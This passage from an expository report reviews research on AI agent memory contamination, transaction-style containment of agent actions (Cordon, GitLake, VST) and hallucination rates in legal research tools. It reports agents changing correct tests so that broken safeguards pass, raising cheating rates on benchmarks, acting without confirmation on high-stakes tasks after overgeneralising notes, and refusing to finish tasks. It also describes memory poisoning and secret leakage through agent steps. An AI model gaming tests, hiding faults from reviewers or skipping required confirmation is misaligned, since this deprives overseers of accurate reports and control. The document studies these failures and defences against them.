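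### Notes that newer models write for themselves

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 with a single user's memory. In one experiment, the agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then put the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, in which the agent should have checked with the user before acting. The table shows how often the agent acted without asking across the 100 coding scenarios.

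| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5% |

The notes often did more harm than the transcripts because they left out the circumstances of what the user had said. For example, a remark about one clean-up was recorded as a rule never to ask for confirmation. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes that writing to shared state should never silently widen the scope of what is recorded, and nearly all these notes would break that rule.

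Reading the notes is not a reliable check, because notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. The full transcripts also had some effect, so some of the overgeneralising happens when the agent uses a memory rather than when it writes one.

In a second experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests and keeping notes on how they did it. They then encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard, such as a security check, was broken. In 82% of runs with its notes, and 3% without memory, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. Across the five Claude models, most of the altered tests had the faulty output as their expected result. A reviewer would see a passing test and would have to read the change to the test to learn that the program was still broken.

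Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, did this in only 5% of runs with notes, though it also refused to finish many of them. But newer models are not reliably safer. On a benchmark where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, the same kind of notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke these failures, so their rates are no better than Yang's for estimating how often the failures happen in everyday use.

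### Contamination that a filter does not detect

A summary can pass on an influence that its wording no longer shows. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. Later agents received a running summary, which always passed a standard toxicity filter. Yet on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, replies based on summaries of the hostile discussions scored 0.097 higher than replies based on summaries of the constructive ones, even when the agents saw only the summary.

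When the agents also saw the message they were replying to, the gap was 0.140. Rewriting the finished summaries cut it only to 0.086, while cleaning each message before it entered the summary cut it to almost zero. This supports cleaning early, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because early cleaning also removed the hostile message that the next agent would have read directly. On a second model, the gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning. For Yang's agent, these results suggest dealing with a convention before the agent turns it into code.

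Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, reports contamination rates from 20% to 100% across 20 models. These rates are not comparable with Yang's, because Wang deliberately inserted false facts, preferences or instructions. The results do suggest that preferences and instructions can persist longer than false facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, inserted preferences and instructions still affected every answer ten turns later, whereas the model corrected a false claim about the capital of France each time. It had learned the capital in training, but it had nothing to compare a preference with. Most of Yang's conventions are also preferences or instructions, so the agent has no obvious basis for rejecting them.

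The same study found that having a model check an answer in a separate, clean context reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Checking in the contaminated context gave inconsistent results and sometimes made things worse. This supports starting code reviews in a fresh session, though here too the fresh check misses a lot.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can also plant harmful records on purpose, sometimes through ordinary queries or a web page that the agent reads.

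### What reused experience adds

Turning memory off would prevent all these failures, but it would also lose the gains that memory brings. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured both on eight sets of tasks, including simulated household chores, science experiments and customer service. The agent first worked through practice tasks. Each memory method then turned those runs into a fixed memory for new tasks.

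| Memory | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79.5 |
| Three earlier methods | 80.3 to 81.7 |
| Short lessons, one to three per practice run | 87.0 |
| The same lessons, linked to the runs they came from | 90.2 |

The earlier methods added only about one to two points on average and lowered the score on some sets of tasks. The linked version scored highest on all eight sets. Its agent could open the original run whenever a lesson was vague, contradicted another lesson or came from a failed attempt. For example, a stored lesson might be that a household task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp, although the run it came from shows otherwise.

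The researchers also examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong. It found no link to memory in the other 48%. Agents sometimes fail even without memory, and when the researchers reran the agent that way, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. With linked lessons the figure was 4.5%, so a good memory can make an agent more consistent as well as more capable.

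These links would also help human reviewers by recording where a lesson came from. The links alone would not have settled the question about last year's patients, because the source record shows a correct answer. The agent or the reviewer would still have had to notice that the second user had specified a different period.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which each member of a workplace team has an agent, and the agents work together on tasks such as scheduling. Giving the agents both private memories and a shared one raised the proportion of necessary facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the privacy instructions. But the proportion of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't have them also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%. The benchmark measures disclosure within a single task and doesn't test whether the shared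 memory makes later answers wrong.

Some designs try to share only what is useful to everyone. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that pools users' reusable experience and stores their preferences separately. This is the right distinction, but Yang's results suggest that it is hard to draw when the experience is code with someone's preference built in. A similar problem arises when agents run on different models. *MemCollab* (2026) found that copying one agent's memory directly to another can lower performance, because the memory mixes useful knowledge with the first model's habits. Accuracy in mathematics and coding improved when the system compared different models' attempts at the same task and stored what the comparison revealed.

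Deleting a bad record may not undo the harm if the agent has already learned from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent turned its past work into skills and later built new skills from those. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Derived entries can be hard to find because an agent's memory often doesn't record which entries came from which.

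### Memory confined to one project

ChatGPT and Claude both offer memory confined to a project, a workspace that groups related conversations and files. This memory can carry facts between conversations in the same project but not into another project. It is a compromise between starting every task fresh and letting everything a user has said influence the next answer.

Research on unrelated memories supports the idea. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on whether one user's stored memories leak into questions where they don't belong. In the worst combination, memories about education inappropriately influenced answers to health questions in 61% of cases. Keeping schoolwork and health in separate projects would prevent that leak. The notes that Liang's agents wrote during coding chores also made them about as careless in everyday matters, such as housing and legal paperwork, as in coding.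 Separate projects would have kept those notes out of the housing and legal tasks.

But project boundaries don't prevent contamination within a project, where people ask similar questions. If the three hospital users shared one project and its memory, the second user's definition could still reach the third. Similarly, a note about deleting an old to-do file could affect a change to the payment system if both belonged to the same software project. None of these experiments tested the project features of ChatGPT or Claude, so how often this happens in either product is unknown.

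Confining memory to projects helps a reviewer more when the projects are small. Suppose a user has had 200 conversations, divided equally among eight projects. A reviewer of one answer then has to consider 24 other conversations instead of 199, which is still too many to reread for every answer. Smaller projects would reduce the number further, but facts that several projects need would have to be repeated in each.

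Facts that everyone needs are safer in a written file than in shared memory. If the hospital's analysts agree that "last year" means the calendar year, they can say so in a short document that the agent reads at the start of every task. A reviewer can then look up the definition the agent was given. If the definition turns out to be wrong, the analysts can correct it in one place, and every answer given since it was written may need rechecking.

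## A system that holds back an agent's changes until the whole task is checked: Cordon

Databases have used transactions to manage shared state for decades. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database commits or aborts as one unit. For example, a bank transfer takes money out of one account and adds it to another. If the system crashes between these two steps, the database restores the first account's balance, so the money doesn't disappear.

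*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The prototype treats everything an agent does for one task as a transaction. It holds back the agent's file changes and outgoing messages until software has checked them together.

### How one rejected task can undo others

In this made-up example, three agents share a purchasing table in which a euro is worth $1.10:

1. Task A changes the rate to 1.01.
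2. Task B reads the new rate, converts €200,000 of spending and records $202,000.
3. Task C reads B's total, adds 5% and records a budget of $212,100.

A reviewer then finds that A's rate was a typing error and rejects task A. Restoring the rate to 1.10 doesn't correct the other two figures. In what is called a cascading abort, B has to abort because it used A's rate, and C has to abort because it used B's total, even though C never read the exchange rate. It is worse if C has already committed, because the database must then either keep a budget based on a rejected rate or withdraw a figure that was supposed to be permanent.

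The standard remedy is to let transactions read only committed data. The University of Washington lecture slide *Avoiding Cascading Aborts* justifies this rule as a way to avoid complex bookkeeping and an uncontrolled number of forced aborts. B then either waits for a decision on A or uses the last committed rate, 1.10, so rejecting A affects no other task. The drawback is delay. If a person has to approve every commit and each task needs the previous one's result, C can't start until the reviewer has approved both A and B.

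The rule works only for data that passes through the database. If a colleague sees A's rate on a screen and types it into the instructions for B, the database has no record that B depends on A. The rule also doesn't help if someone discovers the error after A has committed, so the check before the commit is very important.

### A secret that passes through harmless steps

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs, which happen to contain an API key (a password that lets one program use another). It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a Slack message for on-call staff. Each step is reasonable on its own. But if the key gets into the summary and the summary goes into the message, everyone in the channel can read the key.

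To describe such cases, the paper treats a run as a history of events, H = ⟨e₁, e₂, …⟩, which includes tool calls, results, file changes and approvals. It writes eᵢ ⇝ eⱼ if information or state from event eᵢ influences event eⱼ, and eᵢ ⇝* eⱼ if the influence passes through any number of steps. The dependency set of an effect s, such as a message or a file change, is then

Dep(s) = { eᵢ : eᵢ ⇝* s }.

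The message's dependency set contains the summary and the log, because the summary depends on the log. It contains the note on the fix only if the agent used the note to write the message.

Approving each call separately misses the leak because the approver sees too little of the history. Suppose the message includes the string "a7f3-92", which is the API key in one run and a harmless request number in another. An approver that sees only the text and the channel, whether it is software or a person clicking "allow", can't tell the two calls apart, so any fixed rule for approving them gets one of the runs wrong. A filter that searches outgoing text for known keys would catch an exact copy, but it could miss a key that the agent had encoded or split up.

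### How Cordon runs a task

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools, where it can see each requested action before the action takes effect. It handles a task in three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace and its external actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results each later result, change or message came from.
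2. **Validate.** Cordon checks these records, the pending changes and the pending messages against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and sends the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes, cancels the messages and keeps a record of what happened.

Later steps in the same task read from the shadow copy, so the agent can build on its own unfinished work while nobody else sees it. Cordon can undo the task by deleting the shadow copy, which doesn't touch the real file. If two tasks instead changed the same file directly, restoring the version from before the first task could erase the second task's work.

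In the outage example, validation traces the message back through the summary to the log. If policy doesn't allow secrets in that channel, Cordon aborts the transaction, which also discards the note on the fix, even if nothing was wrong with it. When an action only needs a user's permission, Cordon can keep it in the outbox while the user decides. The permission covers a single action, destination and period of time, so approving one message doesn't approve the next.

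An outbox doesn't suit every external action. An agent that books a meeting room may need the confirmation number before it can write the invitations. The booking then has to go out before the rest of the task can be checked, and cancelling it later may cost money.

### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. They combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk: changes to sensitive files, the same changes hidden inside a command, messages containing secrets, commands that send out material derived from secrets, and mass deletion. Without any defence, the agent committed the violation in all 45 workflows. Adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 violations before they took effect, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

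In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added a line to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Neither violation was apparent from the request to run the command, but each command had run on a shadow copy, so Cordon could check what it had done. A list of pending file changes, much like the diff a coding agent produces, would have been enough to reveal both violations without the dependency set.

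The comparison of 45 with 14 probably exaggerates Cordon's advantage. The researchers chose risks that only show up across several steps, which is what they designed Cordon to detect. They also wrote the adapted versions of the existing defences and tested each workflow against only one type of defence. A company that combined a sandbox, an output filter and human approval might stop more than 14. Cordon stopped all 45, but even if the workflows were a random sample of risky tasks, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

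The researchers also examined Cordon's drawbacks by running the same workflows under three approval policies: approving every risky action, rejecting every one, and approving some while rejecting others.

| | Mean time per task | Tokens used in total | Approval requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, approve | 31.4 s | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, reject | 23.6 s | 1.42 million | 36 |
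| Cordon, mixed | 31.1 s | 1.45 million | 40 |

Runs with Cordon were 24.6% to 27.9% faster than runs without it, not counting the time spent waiting for approval. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to Cordon cutting risky runs short. Cordon would probably slow down harmless tasks, because they offer no such saving and its own work took 22% to 23% of the running time.

The approval times are also optimistic. The figures imply a wait of only 12 or 13 seconds per task when every action was approved. A person who traced a message back through its dependency set would usually need longer. With roughly one request per task, a busy team might soon start approving requests without checking them.

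To test rollback, the researchers ran five scripted failures, 15 trials in all. They compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git.

| | Median time to undo | Median time for the whole recovery | Leftover differences (median) | Trials that could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
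| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The time for the whole recovery includes running the failed step and checking that the agent can continue. Cordon takes longer because it does most of its bookkeeping before anything fails, but the extra time is less than a tenth of a second, which hardly matters in a task that takes 25 seconds. Leftover files matter more. The first two Git methods ignore new files that Git isn't tracking, so those files are still there when the next attempt starts. Reset and clean removes them but failed in the case where the agent had changed file permissions.

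Cordon did not lower scores on ordinary work. On parts of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without. In a set of 40 tasks, that difference would be a single task, so it doesn't suggest that Cordon helps. On parts of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, the agent scored 100% either way. These scores don't measure how often Cordon held up harmless actions, which a team would want to know before installing it.

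### What a commit does and doesn't tell a reviewer

The dependency record is probably the most useful part of Cordon for a reviewer. Anyone who doubts a message can see which files and results it came from without reconstructing this from a long log. But the record is approximate, because Cordon can track that the agent passed a summary to the Slack tool, but not which parts of its working context the model used to write a sentence. A model that read the log at step 2 may repeat a detail from it at step 30 without any tool call connecting the two steps.

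Cordon could instead treat everything in the context as an influence on everything the model writes afterwards. That would miss fewer influences, but after the agent had read one log with a key in it, every later message would count as derived from a secret. Systems that track data labels for security have the same problem (see "An agent that plans before it reads untrusted data: CaMeL"). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon doesn't prove noninterference. Starting the agent with fewer files in its context would make the record more reliable, because fewer influences could go unrecorded.

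A commit also doesn't mean the work is correct. Cordon checks where information came from and where it is going, so a report with a wrong total passes if it breaks no policy. Someone still has to check the total against the sources.

Cordon can't recall a message after sending it, so the agent can at best send a correction. If the system crashes while sending, Cordon doesn't resend the message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicates, but a person may have to find out what happened. Cordon also can't do a normal rollback for tools it can't observe, such as some plugins. It either blocks them or records that the action took place outside its control.

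*Atomix* (2026) also holds back agents' actions, but it focuses more on those that have to happen early. When a task aborts, the system cancels actions it hasn't released and, where possible, compensates for reversible ones that have already happened, for instance by cancelling a booking. This matters when an agent tries several plans at once, because it may already have made bookings for the plans it abandons.

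### Discarding failed steps within a task

Cordon's rollback restores files, but the model's working context may still contain the failed attempt. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, address this problem in a data-analysis agent. They divide a task into short cycles that commit or abort separately. In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, it retries up to twice. The software removes the failed attempt from the agent's memory and keeps that attempt's changes out of the workspace, so later cycles build only on steps that passed. This applies the rule about reading only committed data to the steps of a single task.

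Validation checks for errors when the code runs, asks a language model to criticise the step, and tests whether the code is based on evidence. For the evidence test, a small second model estimates how likely the code is with and without the findings from the exploration in its context. If the findings make little difference, the agent may have guessed, for example by filtering a column on a value it never looked up, so the system makes it try again.

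The researchers tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 analysis tasks over 1,700 data files. With the model Qwen3.5, it scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% against 74.2%. The agent needed more than twice as many code steps as Claude Code with either model. It cost $0.10 per task against $0.08 with Qwen3.5, and $0.61 against $0.12 with GLM-5.2.

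The researchers also tested the agent with its failed attempts left in memory and in the workspace, and the score dropped from 90.0% to 78.3%. This suggests that an agent's own mistakes can mislead it much as another user's records misled the hospital agent. But the test covered only the environmental tasks, one of six subject areas and the one where the design had helped that model most. The agent's score on the same task also typically varied by about 19 points between runs, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

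During these cycles, models rather than people judge whether to accept each step. If they accept a wrong one, the agent builds on it as if it were correct. A reviewer of the finished analysis should also be able to see the discarded attempts, because a figure that passed only on the third try deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first. A record of only the successful steps would not show which figures took several tries.

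### Keeping trial results out of shared memory

*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses transactions to protect memory shared by several agents. The system searches for formulas that predict share prices. Two agents, called miners, propose formulas and ways of testing them, and six evaluators criticise the proposals. Another agent turns the criticism into advice for the next round. To save time, another model predicts the advice the miners would receive a few rounds later, and the miners try working from that prediction.

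The results of such a trial go into a temporary area. So do the evaluators' reports and any proposed additions to the agents' memory. The trial has to pass four checks, in order of cost:

1. The prediction has the right format and goes only to the miners.
2. The miners' output is usable, and its parts agree with each other.
3. The evaluators, who never see the prediction, find no serious risk.
4. The formulas perform well enough on data reserved for development.

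If all four succeed, the system adds everything to shared memory in one step. If any fails, it deletes the temporary area and runs a normal round from the previous state. It keeps a permanent record of the rejected trial outside the memory that guides the agents' ordinary work. The hospital agent stored each exchange without such a check.

During a single run of 1,646 rounds, the system committed 1,308 trials and rolled back 33. The evaluators' findings caused 6 of the rollbacks, and poor performance on the development data caused 27. The first two checks rejected nothing. A rejection rate of 2.5% could mean that the predictions were good or that the checks were lenient. Li, Liu and Liu didn't run the system without the predictions for comparison, so it's impossible to tell which from these figures.

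The system accepted 97.5% of trials whether the predicting model received the information as structured records or as free text, so the structure did not improve the predictions. It does help with auditing. Every record names its recipient in a fixed field, so software can check that no prediction reaches an evaluator. Seeing a prediction would make the evaluator's opinion less independent.

Li, Liu and Liu say they use "transaction" in a narrow sense. Only one trial runs at a time, so no other trial can read its uncommitted results and cascading aborts can't occur. The system also provides no guarantees if a crash interrupts a commit. A database, or an office with many agents, would need stronger guarantees.

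### Agents that work on a branch of the data

Duplicating every table for every task would be slow in a large database, so agents need a kind of shadow copy that is faster to make. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a database branch as a named, isolated state that a task can change independently and that shares as much unchanged data as possible with the state it came from. *Git4Data* (2026) lists several systems that offer branches, including lakeFS, Nessie and Dolt. At the database provider Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025).

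Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system of this kind in *GitLake*. Half of them work for Bauplan Labs, which sells the system. An agent changes tables on its own branch, and a person can inspect the result before merging it into the main version that everyone else reads. Merging updates the list of current tables without copying the data, so it is quick even for large tables.

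GitLake also keeps tables consistent when a calculation that updates several of them fails partway. Suppose a calculation updates a table of orders, then a table of monthly totals that depends on it, and crashes before updating the forecast table. Each table is valid on its own, but the forecast no longer matches the other two. GitLake runs the whole calculation on a temporary branch and publishes all the tables together only if it succeeds, so a crash leaves the main version unchanged.

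The system keeps the failed branch so that someone can find out what went wrong. Using a formal model of the system, Sheng and colleagues found that another agent could start its own branch from the failed one and later merge it into the main version, so the half-finished update would reach everyone. This breaks the rule about reading only committed data, since the second agent builds on work that the system had already rejected. Forbidding branches from failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from repairing the failed step and continuing from there. The researchers leave the problem open. One option would be to allow such branches but refuse to merge them until the whole calculation has run again.

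Creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, and the system has handled hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. Only about ten in 100,000 merge attempts conflict. The tables come from code, so conflicts arise only when two people or agents change that code at the same time. As with code, two changes can merge without a conflict and still be incompatible.

No team could review hundreds of thousands of branches a week by hand. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon, and they have experimented with letting users query several branches before anyone merges them. Users would get answers sooner, but some would rest on unreviewed data. If a reviewer later rejected a branch, someone would have to find every decision based on it, but the database would have no record of decisions people made after reading a query result.

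## Legal research tools confined to a fixed library

Some agents, such as legal research tools, only read documents, so nobody has to roll back their work. But a lawyer who relies on a wrong answer may have to explain it to a judge. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, sell tools meant to prevent this by answering from a fixed library of legal documents.

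### From a question to a cited answer

The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a lawyer asks whether Missouri can prosecute someone for camping on state-owned land:

1. The software turns the question into a search, which may look for matching words or for passages with a similar meaning.
2. The search picks out a small number of documents from the library.
3. The software puts passages from those documents into the model's working context, together with the question.
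4. The model writes an answer, with citations that link to documents in the library.

Lexis+ AI has access to LexisNexis's entire repository of case law, statutes and regulations, which is more than any reviewer could read. But the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools list the documents that the search returned for each answer, so a reviewer can start there. Each citation opens a document, and if a cited case isn't in a library that large, the model probably invented it. The list isn't a complete record of what the answer depends on, because the tools don't show which passages the model received and the model can still write from what it learned in training.

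### What researchers found in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured how well these tools worked. They ran the tests in spring 2024, so the results describe old products. They tested Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which search cases, statutes and regulations, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only about 90,000 practice guides and similar resources. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it a library to search.

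Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 had answers that depend on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't choose the ones that the tools got wrong.

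Graders with legal expertise read every answer. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without a citation. They counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or made a true statement but cited a source that didn't support it. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

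| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Every tool with a library hallucinated less often, but part of the improvement came from not answering. The two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Lexis+ AI had a significantly lower error rate than either of them, even counting only the questions it answered.

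These rates show that a library alone didn't solve the problem, contrary to what some of the companies' marketing had suggested. They don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions.

### Real cases that don't support the answer

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. This was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

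An invented source is fairly easy to expose. Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules, which a lawyer would have discovered by opening the rule. A real source that doesn't support the claim takes longer to catch. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State*, a real 2023 decision, for the claim that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. The court describes that law in the decision but strikes it down. A lawyer who searches the decision for "camping" would find a passage that matches the answer, and might stop reading before reaching the court's conclusion.

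This kind of mistake is easy to make with court opinions because they describe laws and arguments that the court goes on to reject. Reasoning errors occurred in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the model had relevant documents. The most common problem for Lexis+ AI was its search, which failed to find the best sources in 47% of its hallucinated answers. A better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

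Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. If so, readers had no link to use to check the statements most likely to be wrong.

Courts now see both kinds of error. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The true share may be higher, since the tracker can include only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a misused one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant place,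 date and court.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, published the most favourable later results in its report *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%, losing some points for leaving out details.

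The scorers gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The selection of products is a bigger concern. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are absent, Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the big publishers' tools on the harder job of comparing laws across all fifty states. Their 1,647 yes-or-no questions covered unemployment insurance, for example whether a state lets people start a business while receiving benefits. The answer key came from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool some of them had helped build.

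| Tool | Correct answers | Times it wrongly answered yes, by the answer key | Share of the true yeses it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 596 | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 97 | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 181 | 87% |

Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI often answered yes because it had found a law on a related subject. When asked whether states can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it cited laws on deducting child support. It also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other tools.

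STARA's citations allowed the researchers to check the answer key as well as the tool. They reviewed all 181 disputed answers and found that STARA was right in 135 of them, where the government's attorneys had overlooked the provision. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy to 92%. That figure isn't comparable with the other tools' scores, which weren't corrected in the same way. Westlaw AI had more than three times as many disputed answers, and they were often long and mixed relevant sources with irrelevant ones. Of the 47 that the researchers checked, Westlaw AI was right in 5.

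Newer products still make errors that reach the courts. *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, on the law blog beSpacific, describes an April 2026 federal appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer had apparently used the tool after August 2025, more than a year after the Stanford tests, but a single case doesn't establish an error rate.

None of these tests repeated the 2024 questions on the current Lexis and Westlaw products, so they can't show how much those products have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because evaluations appear slowly and measure different tasks. The Vals AI results suggest that a good tool can now match or beat a lawyer on many questions, but the fifty-state results suggest that this depends heavily on the task, and neither justifies leaving the citations unchecked.

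### Agents that search the open web

An agent with web search can reach far more material, but its reviewer has to judge whether each site is reliable as well as whether it supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited "deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a report, and search engines that write answers. It split their answers into statements and used a language model, validated against human judgements, to check whether the listed sources supported each one. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher figures from a different test, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search.

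In a report with 50 citations, an accuracy of 94% leaves 3 citations that don't support their statements, and an accuracy of 40% leaves 30. As in law, these can be hard to spot. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can give readers false confidence in claims that the pages don't support. (Similar audits of scientific reports appear in "Research divided among agents with separate contexts".)

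It would be a mistake to put these percentages next to the legal ones and conclude that either kind of tool is more reliable:

| Study | What it counted | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers with at least one false statement or citation | Legal experts | 17% to 33% for tools with a library |
| Vals AI | Points for accuracy, with partial credit | Lawyers and law librarians | 78% to 81% for all AI products |
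| Afane and colleagues | Correct yes-or-no answers | Comparison with a government survey | 58% and 64% for the commercial tools |
| *DeepTRACE* | Accurate citations | A language model | 40% to 80% |

A tool looks worse when errors are counted per answer than when they are counted per citation. If each citation independently has a 94% chance of being right, an answer with six citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.94⁶). So the best web result (94% of citations correct) and the worst legal result (33% of answers with errors) could come from equally reliable tools.

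The studies also define support differently. In the 2024 legal tests, a citation to an overruled case failed even if the case contained exactly what the tool claimed. An audit that only compares a statement with the linked page would accept that citation.

Of these four studies, only the one by Vals AI gave the same questions to tools with a legal library and to one that searched the web. The 6-point gap it found in source quality is the best evidence here that a closed library improves citations. But the products may differ in other ways, such as the underlying model, and each question included the jurisdiction whose law the tools should search.

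### What a closed library leaves out

Ask Practical Law AI had the smallest library in the 2024 tests and the most gaps. It failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the questions, mainly because its guides didn't cover them. Lawyers notice when a tool doesn't answer, so it is worse when the library contains enough for a plausible answer but lacks the document that would change it.

Vals AI asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The expected answer was three, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July 2025. None of the legal tools found Colorado's law, so none could report that it had just lapsed. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, but cited only an article, not a statute. ChatGPT's sources scored higher than the legal tools' in only one category, questions that needed the latest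 information.

STARA searched only statutes in its test, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set through regulations or policy documents. Statutes can also contain expired rules. Michigan's code still includes a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. The passage was real and STARA quoted its date limit, but it was unclear from the question whether expired rules should count.

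Mistaken negative answers are especially hard to review. STARA wrongly answered no 69 times. The researchers could check a yes by opening the statute it cited, but a no cited no statute, so they had to search the state's laws again. A reviewer would also have to repeat the search to check a statement such as "no court has ruled on this point", which is only as reliable as the library and the original search.

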